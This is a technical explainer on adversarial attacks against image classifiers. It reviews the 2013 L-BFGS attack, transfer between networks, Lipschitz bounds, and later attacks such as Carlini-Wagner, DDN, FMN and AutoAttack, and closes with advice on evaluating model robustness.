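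For AlexNet, the average RMS over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 levels of an 8-bit image, which explains why people can't see the change. This RMS is a ninth of the smallest MNIST figure, but a photograph has many more values. If the RMS is taken over 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, the ℓ2 norm is about 2.5, compared with 1.6 for digits. AlexNet therefore looks much more fragile than the digit classifiers per pixel, but slightly less fragile in ℓ2.

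### Why random noise does so much less

Szegedy and colleagues compared these perturbations with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to each pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times the size of the smallest average perturbation, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Clipping the noisy images to the valid range would reduce the RMS change to a black pixel to about 0.5, still more than eight times the size of that perturbation.

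Noise, like a random step, is mostly in directions that don't bring the image closer to the decision boundary. Noise with standard deviation σ per pixel moves the image along any fixed direction by an amount that also has standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1, a flat boundary 1.6 away is 16 standard deviations away, and neither sigmoid network misclassified any of its training images at that level. With σ = 1, the same boundary is only 1.6 standard deviations away, and each digit has nine wrong classes, so frequent errors are unsurprising.

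### Reading the transfer tables

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether images made to fool one network would fool the others. In their tables, each row is the network that was attacked, each column is the network that classified the resulting images, and each entry is the percentage it got wrong. The diagonal entries are 100% by construction, because they show each network classifying the images made to fool it.

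An entry is hard to interpret without the column's error on clean images. The linear classifier with λ = 1 got 21.2% of the clean training images wrong, so its 21.1% error on images made for the smaller sigmoid network is not evidence of transfer. By contrast, the smaller sigmoid network made no errors on clean training images, so nearly all of its 20.3% error on images made for the larger sigmoid network is transfer. The larger network's error on images made for the smaller one was only 6.6%.

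The rows also differ in perturbation size. Images made for the linear classifier with λ = 1 fooled the sigmoid networks almost half the time, but their perturbations were more than twice as large as those made for the sigmoid networks.

A second experiment tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. Each network misclassified about 2% of the clean test images. They then used the attack to perturb the test images.

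| Perturbation | RMS | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
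| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The perturbations made for A raised C's error only to 5.9% at their original size, but to 43% when enlarged to 0.1. Noise of that size gave at most 2.8% error on any of the three networks. So the networks share directions in which they are vulnerable, even when they have no training images in common.

The printed formula for enlarging the perturbation would shrink it instead. It divides the perturbation by its ℓ2 norm and multiplies by 0.1, which would give an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, about a sixteenth of the original length. An RMS of 0.1 requires an ℓ2 norm of 2.8.

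The jump from 5.9% to 43% has a geometric explanation. A minimum-norm attack stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary of the network it is attacking. Suppose a second network has a flat boundary at the same distance, but in a direction 45 degrees away. The perturbation then covers only 71% of the distance to that boundary and fails to transfer. Enlarging it by two-thirds, roughly the change from 0.06 to 0.1, takes it to 118% of the distance, so it succeeds. Transfer rates measured with minimum-size perturbations therefore understate how much two networks have in common.

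Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting, and tried training on them. A network with two layers of 100 units trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout. They saw the improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. Later researchers used adversarial training mainly to make networks more robust, which often meant losing some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

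### Are adversarial images isolated points?

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare but densely spread, like the rational numbers. A random draw from the real numbers almost never hits a rational, yet there are rationals arbitrarily close to every real number. If this were literally true of adversarial examples, almost any small random change to an adversarial image would restore the correct label.

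Tabacof and Valle tested this on logistic regression and a convolutional network for MNIST, and on OverFeat, a 2013 network for ImageNet. They made 125 adversarial images for each model. For OverFeat, they used five photographs from each of five classes, with five target labels per photograph. They then added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image and its original, 100 times at each noise level, and recorded the model's labels. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the perturbation.

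The adversarial images lay in extended regions of the input space rather than at isolated points. Changing the labels of all of them took noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation. The unperturbed images were much more stable under noise than the adversarial ones. Tabacof and Valle suggest that these regions help explain why adversarial images transfer between networks, because a second network with a slightly different decision boundary still misclassifies much of each region.

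Any attack that stops just past the decision boundary would produce this lower stability, even if the adversarial region filled half the input space. The result therefore doesn't have to mean that adversarial regions are small or oddly shaped. Suppose the boundary near an MNIST image is flat, and the added noise has the same RMS as the adversarial perturbation. The noise then moves the image towards or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of only 1/28 of the perturbation's length. The original image is 28 standard deviations from the boundary, while the adversarial image is so close to it that noise can easily push it back across.

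A flat boundary can't explain all the results, however. For OverFeat, the 100 noisy copies of an image almost always either all kept their label or all changed it. Noise centred on zero would push only about half the copies back across a flat boundary, so when all of them switch, the boundary probably curves around the adversarial image. OverFeat was also more sensitive to noise drawn from the actual distribution of pixel changes than to Gaussian noise, which has fewer extreme values. The type of noise mattered much less on MNIST.

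Tabacof and Valle describe the shallow MNIST classifier, a logistic regression, as apparently more robust than the deep one, a convolutional network, but their evidence is mixed. Weak noise returned more of the logistic regression's adversarial images to the correct class than of the convolutional network's, but strong noise left more of them adversarial. The pixel changes had an average standard deviation of 18.3 grey levels for the logistic regression and 23.0 for the convolutional network, so by this measure the convolutional network was harder to fool.

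### How the L-BFGS objective shapes a perturbation

In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) tested the L-BFGS attack's loss without its solver. They attacked ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, with plain gradient steps and compared four ways to compute the step: the gradient of the targeted cross-entropy, as in L-BFGS; the sign of that gradient, as in iterated FGSM; the gradient of the target's logit alone; and the gradient of a combination of the target's logit and the largest other logit, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. They did not test L-BFGS-B's curvature estimates or line search.

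For a target label c, the cross-entropy step is a sum of the directions ∇z_c − ∇z_k over the other classes k, each weighted by its probability p_k. At the start, the network gives nearly all its probability to the original class, so the step raises the target's logit and lowers the original class's logit. The weights add up to 1 − p_c, so they total 0.1 when the target's probability reaches 0.9 and 0.001 when it reaches 0.999. The perturbation therefore almost stops growing soon after the label changes.

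In one experiment they scaled every step so that its absolute pixel changes had the same sum. The figures are averages over 1,000 images.

| Source of the step | Iterations until the label changed |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55 |
| Target's logit | 80 |
| Target's logit and its closest rival | 95 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 116 |

Cross-entropy also needed the smallest total ℓ2 perturbation. This weakens the case against it as a loss for minimum-norm attacks, at least on an ordinary network where its gradient doesn't vanish at the start. But the comparison is unfair to the sign step, which is designed for ℓ∞, because fixing the sum of the absolute changes is an ℓ1 limit. When every gradient was instead multiplied by the same constant, the sign step was the fastest, at 80 iterations against 114 for cross-entropy, because its steps were much larger.

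Ozbulak and colleagues expect cross-entropy examples to transfer less often because the loss stops pushing once the target's probability is high. An undated poster by Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, *Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain*, gives transfer rates for 1,000 adversarial examples per attack, all made on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Perturbation | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
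|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 5.7% | 32% | 20% | 9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 6.1% | 35% | 20% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent on the target's logit | 6.2% | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 5.7% | 51% | 38% | 25% |

L-BFGS transferred least, or tied for least, to every network. Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred much better with perturbations of the same reported size, so size can't explain the gap. The results include no row for clean images, so the attack may not have caused some of the errors. This could be why AlexNet, the least accurate of the three networks, has the highest figures, and ResNet-152, the most closely related to ResNet-50, has the lowest.

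### What later work found about transfer

Researchers have since made transfer far more reliable, mostly by giving up on minimal perturbations. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred attacks, mostly using ResNet-50 as the source and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. That limit allows an RMS of up to 0.063, almost ten times what Szegedy and colleagues needed on AlexNet. Some of the untargeted results were:

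| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Iterated FGSM almost always fools ResNet-50, the source model, but transfers to VGG-16 less often than single-step FGSM because it overfits to the source. MEF searches for perturbations around which the loss stays high, so that small changes don't undo them. OPS combines gradients from randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the input. A minimum-norm perturbation lies at the source model's decision boundary, so it has little of the stability that MEF and OPS are designed to produce.

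Every gradient-based attack in the comparison scored between 39% and 50% against one adversarially trained network, including attacks that were weak elsewhere. This suggests that most of the network's errors would have occurred without an attack, so the warning about baselines applies here too.

Szegedy and colleagues gave their attack a target label but counted it as transferring if a second network gave any wrong answer. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) notes that making the second network give the chosen label is harder. In one extreme case from Wang and colleagues, a targeted attack succeeded on every image against ResNet-50 but on 6.2% of images against VGG-16, although the best attack reached 80.5%.

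Transfer also depends on the pair of networks. In the 2013 results, perturbations made for A fooled B 26.2% of the time, but those made for B fooled A only 6.25% of the time. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) links high transfer to shared pretraining and a shared base network, and notes that low transfer may reflect a poor match between source and target instead of a robust target. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* reports that targeted examples transfer much better from networks trained to resist small perturbations, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds higher transfer from adversarially trained models.

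The 2013 experiments did not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* extends its account of predictive patterns to transfer, arguing that networks trained on separate samples of the same data are likely to learn similar patterns. This fits the result for the two halves of MNIST. It also implies that networks relying on different patterns shouldn't share adversarial examples, and *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs such a case. A linear and a quadratic classifier for 3s and 7s initially shared more than 60% of their adversarial examples at an ℓ2 norm of 4. After the experimenters added an artificial pattern to the images, both classifiers remained vulnerable, but to different perturbations, and the quadratic one now depended on two pixels in the centre.

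*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that adversarial examples hardly transfer between more realistic networks when one learned from labels and the other learned by a different method, such as contrastive learning, which compares images with each other. The patterns that networks share may therefore depend on the training method as much as on the data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that researchers still lack an explanation of transfer in terms of a network's internal representations. It proposes that networks store features in overlapping directions, and that networks with similar overlaps are vulnerable to the same perturbations.

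### Why the Lipschitz bounds prove so little

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability in the network's layers. A layer's Lipschitz constant L_k is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. ReLU and max-pooling never increase distances, so L_k is at most the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix. The product of all the layers' constants is an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) describes this as the first such bound for a neural network.

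For AlexNet's eight layers of weights, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000, excluding the normalisation layers, which have their own factors.

A bound of this kind can guarantee that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance. A perturbation of ℓ2 norm d changes the vector of logits by at most Ld, so it changes the gap between any two logits by at most √2·Ld. The label therefore can't change as long as

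d < margin / (√2·L)

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for other norms. With L = 793,000 and a margin of 10, the guaranteed distance is 0.000009. The smallest change an 8-bit image can record is one level in one colour value, a perturbation of 0.0039, so the guarantee doesn't cover any change to such an image.

This does not show that AlexNet has adversarial examples at that distance or any other. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged and the true constant is 1. Multiplying the constants amounts to assuming that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues say that large bounds don't imply adversarial examples,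 while small ones rule them out. The second claim holds only if "small" means small compared with the margin, because dividing all the logits by a million makes the bound tiny without moving the decision boundary.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They also estimated that the product overshoots by a factor of about π for each activation layer, if the layers on either side each stretch one direction far more than the rest and those directions are unrelated. Over AlexNet's seven activation layers, that would be a factor of about 3,000, which would lower the bound to roughly 260. They present this as the best improvement one can hope for. Even with that improvement, a margin of 10 would guarantee a distance of only 0.027, about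 a hundredth of the size of the perturbations that the attack found.

*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) obtains tighter bounds for AlexNet and other networks by considering only small perturbations around a given image. But Brau and colleagues point out that a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant doesn't move the decision boundary farther from the images. Training has to keep the constant small and the margins large to do that.

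Szegedy and colleagues had suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and later work has used this idea more than the bounds themselves. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. A single forward pass then gives both the label and a distance within which the label is guaranteed not to change. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they improved certified accuracy at a distance of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are labelled correctly and whose guarantee covers the chosen distance. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, changes each value by about two-thirds of one 8-bit level.

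## Choosing between L-BFGS-B and later attacks

The L-BFGS-B attack uses a loss that can push an image well past the decision boundary, and it takes many runs to find the constant C. Its line search also makes the amount of computation per iteration hard to predict. Later attacks change one or more of these features. To choose between them, an evaluator needs to know what each attack measures, how many forward and backward passes it takes, and how close it comes to the smallest known perturbation.

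### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty form of the 2013 attack but replaced the loss, the treatment of the bounds and the solver. For a target label t, their loss is

f(x′) = max(max_{k≠t} z_k − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, this is the margin loss described earlier, which keeps a large C from pushing the image far past the boundary. With a larger κ, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ. In the two-pixel classifier with the score 3x_1 + 4x_2 − 6, raising κ to 0.5 lengthens the perturbation from 0.5 to 0.6. An attacker might accept the longer perturbation because the example is more likely to transfer to other models.

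Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. For random targets, the average ℓ2 distance was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss, a reduction of about 20%. Attacks with either loss always succeeded, while attacks with three losses built on the softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases.

To keep pixels within their bounds, Carlini and Wagner write each one as

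x′_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every value of w_i gives a valid pixel, and the attacker can optimise w without bounds. However, the derivative of the pixel with respect to w_i is 2x′_i(1 − x′_i), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99, so pixels near black or white change slowly. L-BFGS-B avoids this problem by handling bounds directly, so the change of variables is useful mainly because it allows the use of other optimisers. It also did not shorten the perturbations compared with clipping the pixels after each step, which gave an average distance of 3.41.

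They chose the Adam optimiser, which found perturbations as good as those from plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, but converged much faster. Adam keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so each coordinate gets its own step size. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

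Carlini and Wagner's attack still searches over the constant. In their comparison of losses, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. The L-BFGS-B search described earlier needs at most about 5,000 iterations. Much of the difference is precautionary, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Even so, they described their ℓ2 attack as 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, so its advantages were greater reliability and smaller perturbations.

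The attack produced much smaller ℓ2 distances than DeepFool. With the easiest target, its average was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. The ℓ∞ results were closer. Iterated FGSM did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, although the paper claims smaller distances than earlier attacks throughout.

None of these comparisons includes L-BFGS, so they don't show how well L-BFGS-B would do on an ordinary network with the new loss. Some of the improvement might be possible without Adam.

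### Avoiding the search for C

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN, an attack that doesn't need a penalty constant. DDN uses the gradient only to choose a direction, then places the image at a set radius from the original. The next radius is smaller if the model misclassifies the image and larger if it doesn't.

In the two-pixel example, the best direction is always (3, 4) and the boundary is 0.5 away. Suppose the radius starts at 0.6 and changes by 5% at each step. It shrinks to 0.57, 0.54, 0.51 and then 0.49, where the attack fails, so it grows back to 0.513. After that, each pair of shrinking and growing steps reduces the radius by 0.25%, because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. After 26 gradients, the shortest successful perturbation has length 0.5005. The penalty method could use that many gradients on its first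 few values of C.

In a deep network, the direction also changes from step to step, so DDN adjusts direction and radius together. The 2018 DDN paper reports ℓ2 distances comparable to those of the best attacks of the time, in far fewer iterations.

The fast minimum-norm attack, FMN, applies a similar idea to the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and to ℓ0, the number of changed coordinates. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings, describes the attack as starting from the original image with no limit on the perturbation, so that the first steps can explore freely. FMN then alternates between moving the image towards the wrong label within the current limit ε and lowering ε while the image is adversarial.

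Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, reports that the fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack found smaller perturbations faster than earlier attacks under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, it performed about as well as the best of them. In 2026 experiments by Shirian and colleagues, FMN fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 96% of images with an ℓ1 budget of 4, the same share as APGD.

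Other attacks keep a penalty weight but adjust it during a single run. Two examples are ALMA, which uses an augmented Lagrangian, and PDGD (primal-dual gradient descent). Both increase the weight on misclassification while the model still classifies the image correctly and reduce it once the label changes. This keeps the basic idea of the 2013 attack but removes the outer loop over C.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

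Published comparisons often give one attack far more computation than another. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Their program also records the closest adversarial example found during a run, even if the attack returns a worse one.

AttackBench runs a fixed-budget attack at up to ten values of ε to search for the smallest one that succeeds, and the 2,000 passes are split among these runs.

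The score, called optimality, compares each attack with the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Let ε_0 be the largest of these best distances over the test images. If an attack fails on an image or finds only a distance greater than ε_0, its distance for that image counts as ε_0. Cinà and colleagues define optimality using areas under curves of accuracy against ε, which is equivalent to

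optimality = (ε_0 − attack's average distance) / (ε_0 − average best distance)

where both averages cover the images that the model originally classified correctly.

For example, suppose the best distances for three images are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and an attack finds 0.3 and 0.4 for the first two but fails on the third. Its optimality is 93%. The failure doesn't lower its score, because the third image sets ε_0. If that image's best distance were 10 instead, the same results would score 99.5%. A single very robust image can therefore raise all the scores towards 100%, where small differences in score may correspond to sizeable differences in distance on typical images.

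The following ℓ2 results are for three CIFAR-10 models: one undefended, one adversarially trained, and one with a defence that masks gradients. Targeted APGD runs APGD towards several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

| Attack | Question it answers directly | Passes per image, undefended model | Optimality, undefended | Optimality, adversarially trained | Optimality, masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
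| One gradient step | Fixed budget | 60 | 45.5% | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| DeepFool | Minimum norm | 28 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Minimum norm | 1,998 | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% |
| FMN | Minimum norm | 2,000 | 97.6% | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| DDN | Minimum norm | 2,000 | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| APGD | Fixed budget | 1,896 | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.8% |
| Targeted APGD | Fixed budget | 1,115 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 93.9% |
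| ALMA | Minimum norm | 1,998 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 37.6% |

DeepFool is efficient on the undefended model, where 28 passes get it two-thirds of the way to the best known result, but it is almost useless against masked gradients. ALMA has the best score on the adversarially trained model and one of the worst on the masked one, so an evaluator who ran only ALMA could easily mistake the masked model for a robust one.

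The Carlini and Wagner attack scores within a few points of the best attacks on the first two models, even though AttackBench limits it to about 1,000 gradients, 1/200 of the number Carlini and Wagner used to compare losses. This suggests that most of their original computation did little to reduce the distance.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient or project it so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step. The top-ranked ones also reduce the step size as they run. Only some use momentum or Adam. An attack can therefore get close to the best known distances without estimating curvature, at least when it can compute 1,000 gradients.

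An attack's implementation can matter as much as the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code had an average optimality of 90.9%, while the ART library's version had 26% because it used five random starts and ran out of passes. The number of passes also doesn't reliably predict running time. On the adversarially trained model, the original ℓ2 APGD took 709 seconds and the AdvLib library's version took 277, although AdvLib used slightly more passes and the scores were nearly equal.

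AttackBench doesn't list an L-BFGS attack, so its results show how later attacks perform with 2,000 passes but not how far L-BFGS-B would fall behind them.

### AutoAttack and minimum-norm ensembles

The table also shows why evaluators combine attacks. AutoAttack tests robustness at a fixed perturbation budget by running four attacks in sequence. Two of them are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a rescaled margin. The rescaling divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the result.

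AutoAttack needs no tuning, but the number of passes it takes depends on the model. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues measured averages of 372 to 7,006 passes per image under ℓ2 on the 13 defences they held out for testing. An image that survives has to go through all four attacks. The averages are close to what we would expect if each surviving image took about 9,800 passes and every other image about 200.

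Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks to get a result for every ε with a fixed amount of computation. Their pool has seven solvers: FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD, the ℓ0 attack σ-zero, and their own minimum-norm version of APGD. It doesn't include L-BFGS or the Carlini and Wagner attack. Each run lasts 500 steps, or 1,000 passes. The pool includes the basic run, runs towards each of the nine most probable wrong classes and, for most solvers, runs from five random starting points.

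They used 17 models to decide how to divide the passes. Starting with no runs, their algorithm repeatedly added the new run, or the extension of an existing run, that raised average optimality most per extra pass. This produced ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each larger ensemble continues the runs of the smaller one, so an evaluator can begin with 4,000 passes and add more later.

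They then tested the ensembles on the 13 held-out defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The table shows the number of defences on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Optimality, 4,000 passes | Optimality, 12,000 passes | Accuracy at the standard ε, 12,000 passes | Average change in accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
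| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The optimality columns probably favour the ensembles somewhat, because the best known distances come from the same pool of solvers. AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and drew straight lines between the results. The comparison at the standard ε has neither problem, and the ensembles are still stronger under ℓ2.

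AutoAttack left one ImageNet model with 20.3% accuracy under ℓ2, using 2,204 passes per image. The 4,000-pass ensemble left it with 16.8% and the 12,000-pass ensemble with 15.5%, so the ensemble's better results took more computation.

The 4,000-pass ℓ2 ensemble uses 1,000 passes for ALMA, 1,400 for PDGD and 1,600 for the new version of APGD. It leaves out DDN, although DDN shared first place under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench. An ensemble gains little from a strong attack that succeeds on the same images as the others. ALMA and PDGD, which together get 60% of the passes, both adjust a penalty weight as they run, so the penalty idea has outlasted L-BFGS-B.

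Distances for every image also show where model rankings change with perturbation size. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 size of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model had 71.1% accuracy and another, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, had 58.9%. The second model was more accurate at larger sizes. Scionis and colleagues score each model by the area under its accuracy curve, relative to that of an ideal model that is as robust on each image as the best model for that image. The second model scores slightly higher by this measure, 60.4% to 59.5%. On ImageNet, all ten models changed rank by at least two places as the ℓ∞ limit varied.

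Every attack in the pool needs the model's gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack is partly protected against this problem because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so the two evaluations complement each other.

### Where quasi-Newton attacks still fit

Papers now mention L-BFGS mostly as history. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls it the first milestone in adversarial attacks and repeats the 2013 paper's inconsistency about the constant c.

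Quasi-Newton methods are more attractive when there are few variables. The LP-BFGS ("limited pixel BFGS") attack of 2022 selects the pixels that most affect the prediction, then runs BFGS on those alone. With 100 pixel values, the full curvature matrix has only 10,000 entries, so the attack doesn't need the limited-memory approximation.

Simpler updates suit large evaluations because graphics processors are fastest when they apply the same operation to many images at once. Carlini and Wagner report that running hundreds of instances of their ℓ2 attack in parallel made it 10 to 100 times faster. A sign step or an Adam step uses the same operations for every image in the batch. In L-BFGS-B, the line search may accept its first step for one image but need six evaluations for another, and the images' pixels reach the bounds at different points along the path.

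If an evaluator stacks 128 images into one long vector for a single solver, the solver chooses one step length for all 128, so one difficult image can slow progress on the rest. Ten correction pairs also describe the curvature in at most 20 directions, which is fewer than one per image. Running a separate solver for each image avoids both problems, but with SciPy it means copying an image and its gradient between the graphics processor and the main processor at every evaluation. These drawbacks don't matter much for a single image or a small model.

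### Is this model robust at ε?

For an evaluator with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, AutoAttack is the natural first choice. If its attacks fail on about half the images, it will take roughly 5,000 passes per image, or 5 million in all. A short APGD run beforehand can expose a weak model early, since a model that fails on most images in that run needs no further testing.

The surviving share is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy at 8/255. The evaluator should then run the checks for masked gradients and, if the model has an unusual defence, design an attack for that defence. Under ℓ2, the 4,000-pass ensemble is worth adding because it often found examples that AutoAttack missed.

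L-BFGS-B can serve as a second check here without a search for C. An ℓ∞ limit is itself a box constraint, because it keeps each pixel between x_i − ε and x_i + ε. The evaluator can combine these bounds with the pixel range of 0 to 1, pass the tighter ones to the solver, and minimise the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong label. This is practical for a few dozen of the surviving images, with several random starts and several target labels for each. Any success lowers the estimate of the model's accuracy.

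### How far is the boundary from this input?

Suppose the evaluator wants the smallest adversarial perturbation for one image, measured in ℓ2. DeepFool gives a first distance of, say, 0.31 in about 30 passes. DDN or FMN might then reduce it to 0.24 in 1,000 steps. Attacking one image takes little compute, so it makes sense to also run ALMA, APGD with a search over ε, and L-BFGS-B with the squared norm, each from several starting points.

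If L-BFGS-B finds an adversarial example at distance 0.25 and the best of the other attacks finds one at 0.24, the evaluator should report that the boundary is at most 0.24 away. Close agreement between attacks that work differently makes it more plausible that 0.24 is near the minimum, but they could all have missed a closer example.

For some values of ε, the distance is also enough to tell whether the model is robust within that fixed budget. A perturbation of 0.24 changes the label of this image, so the model is not robust on it at ε = 0.3. The distance does not show whether the model is robust at ε = 0.2.
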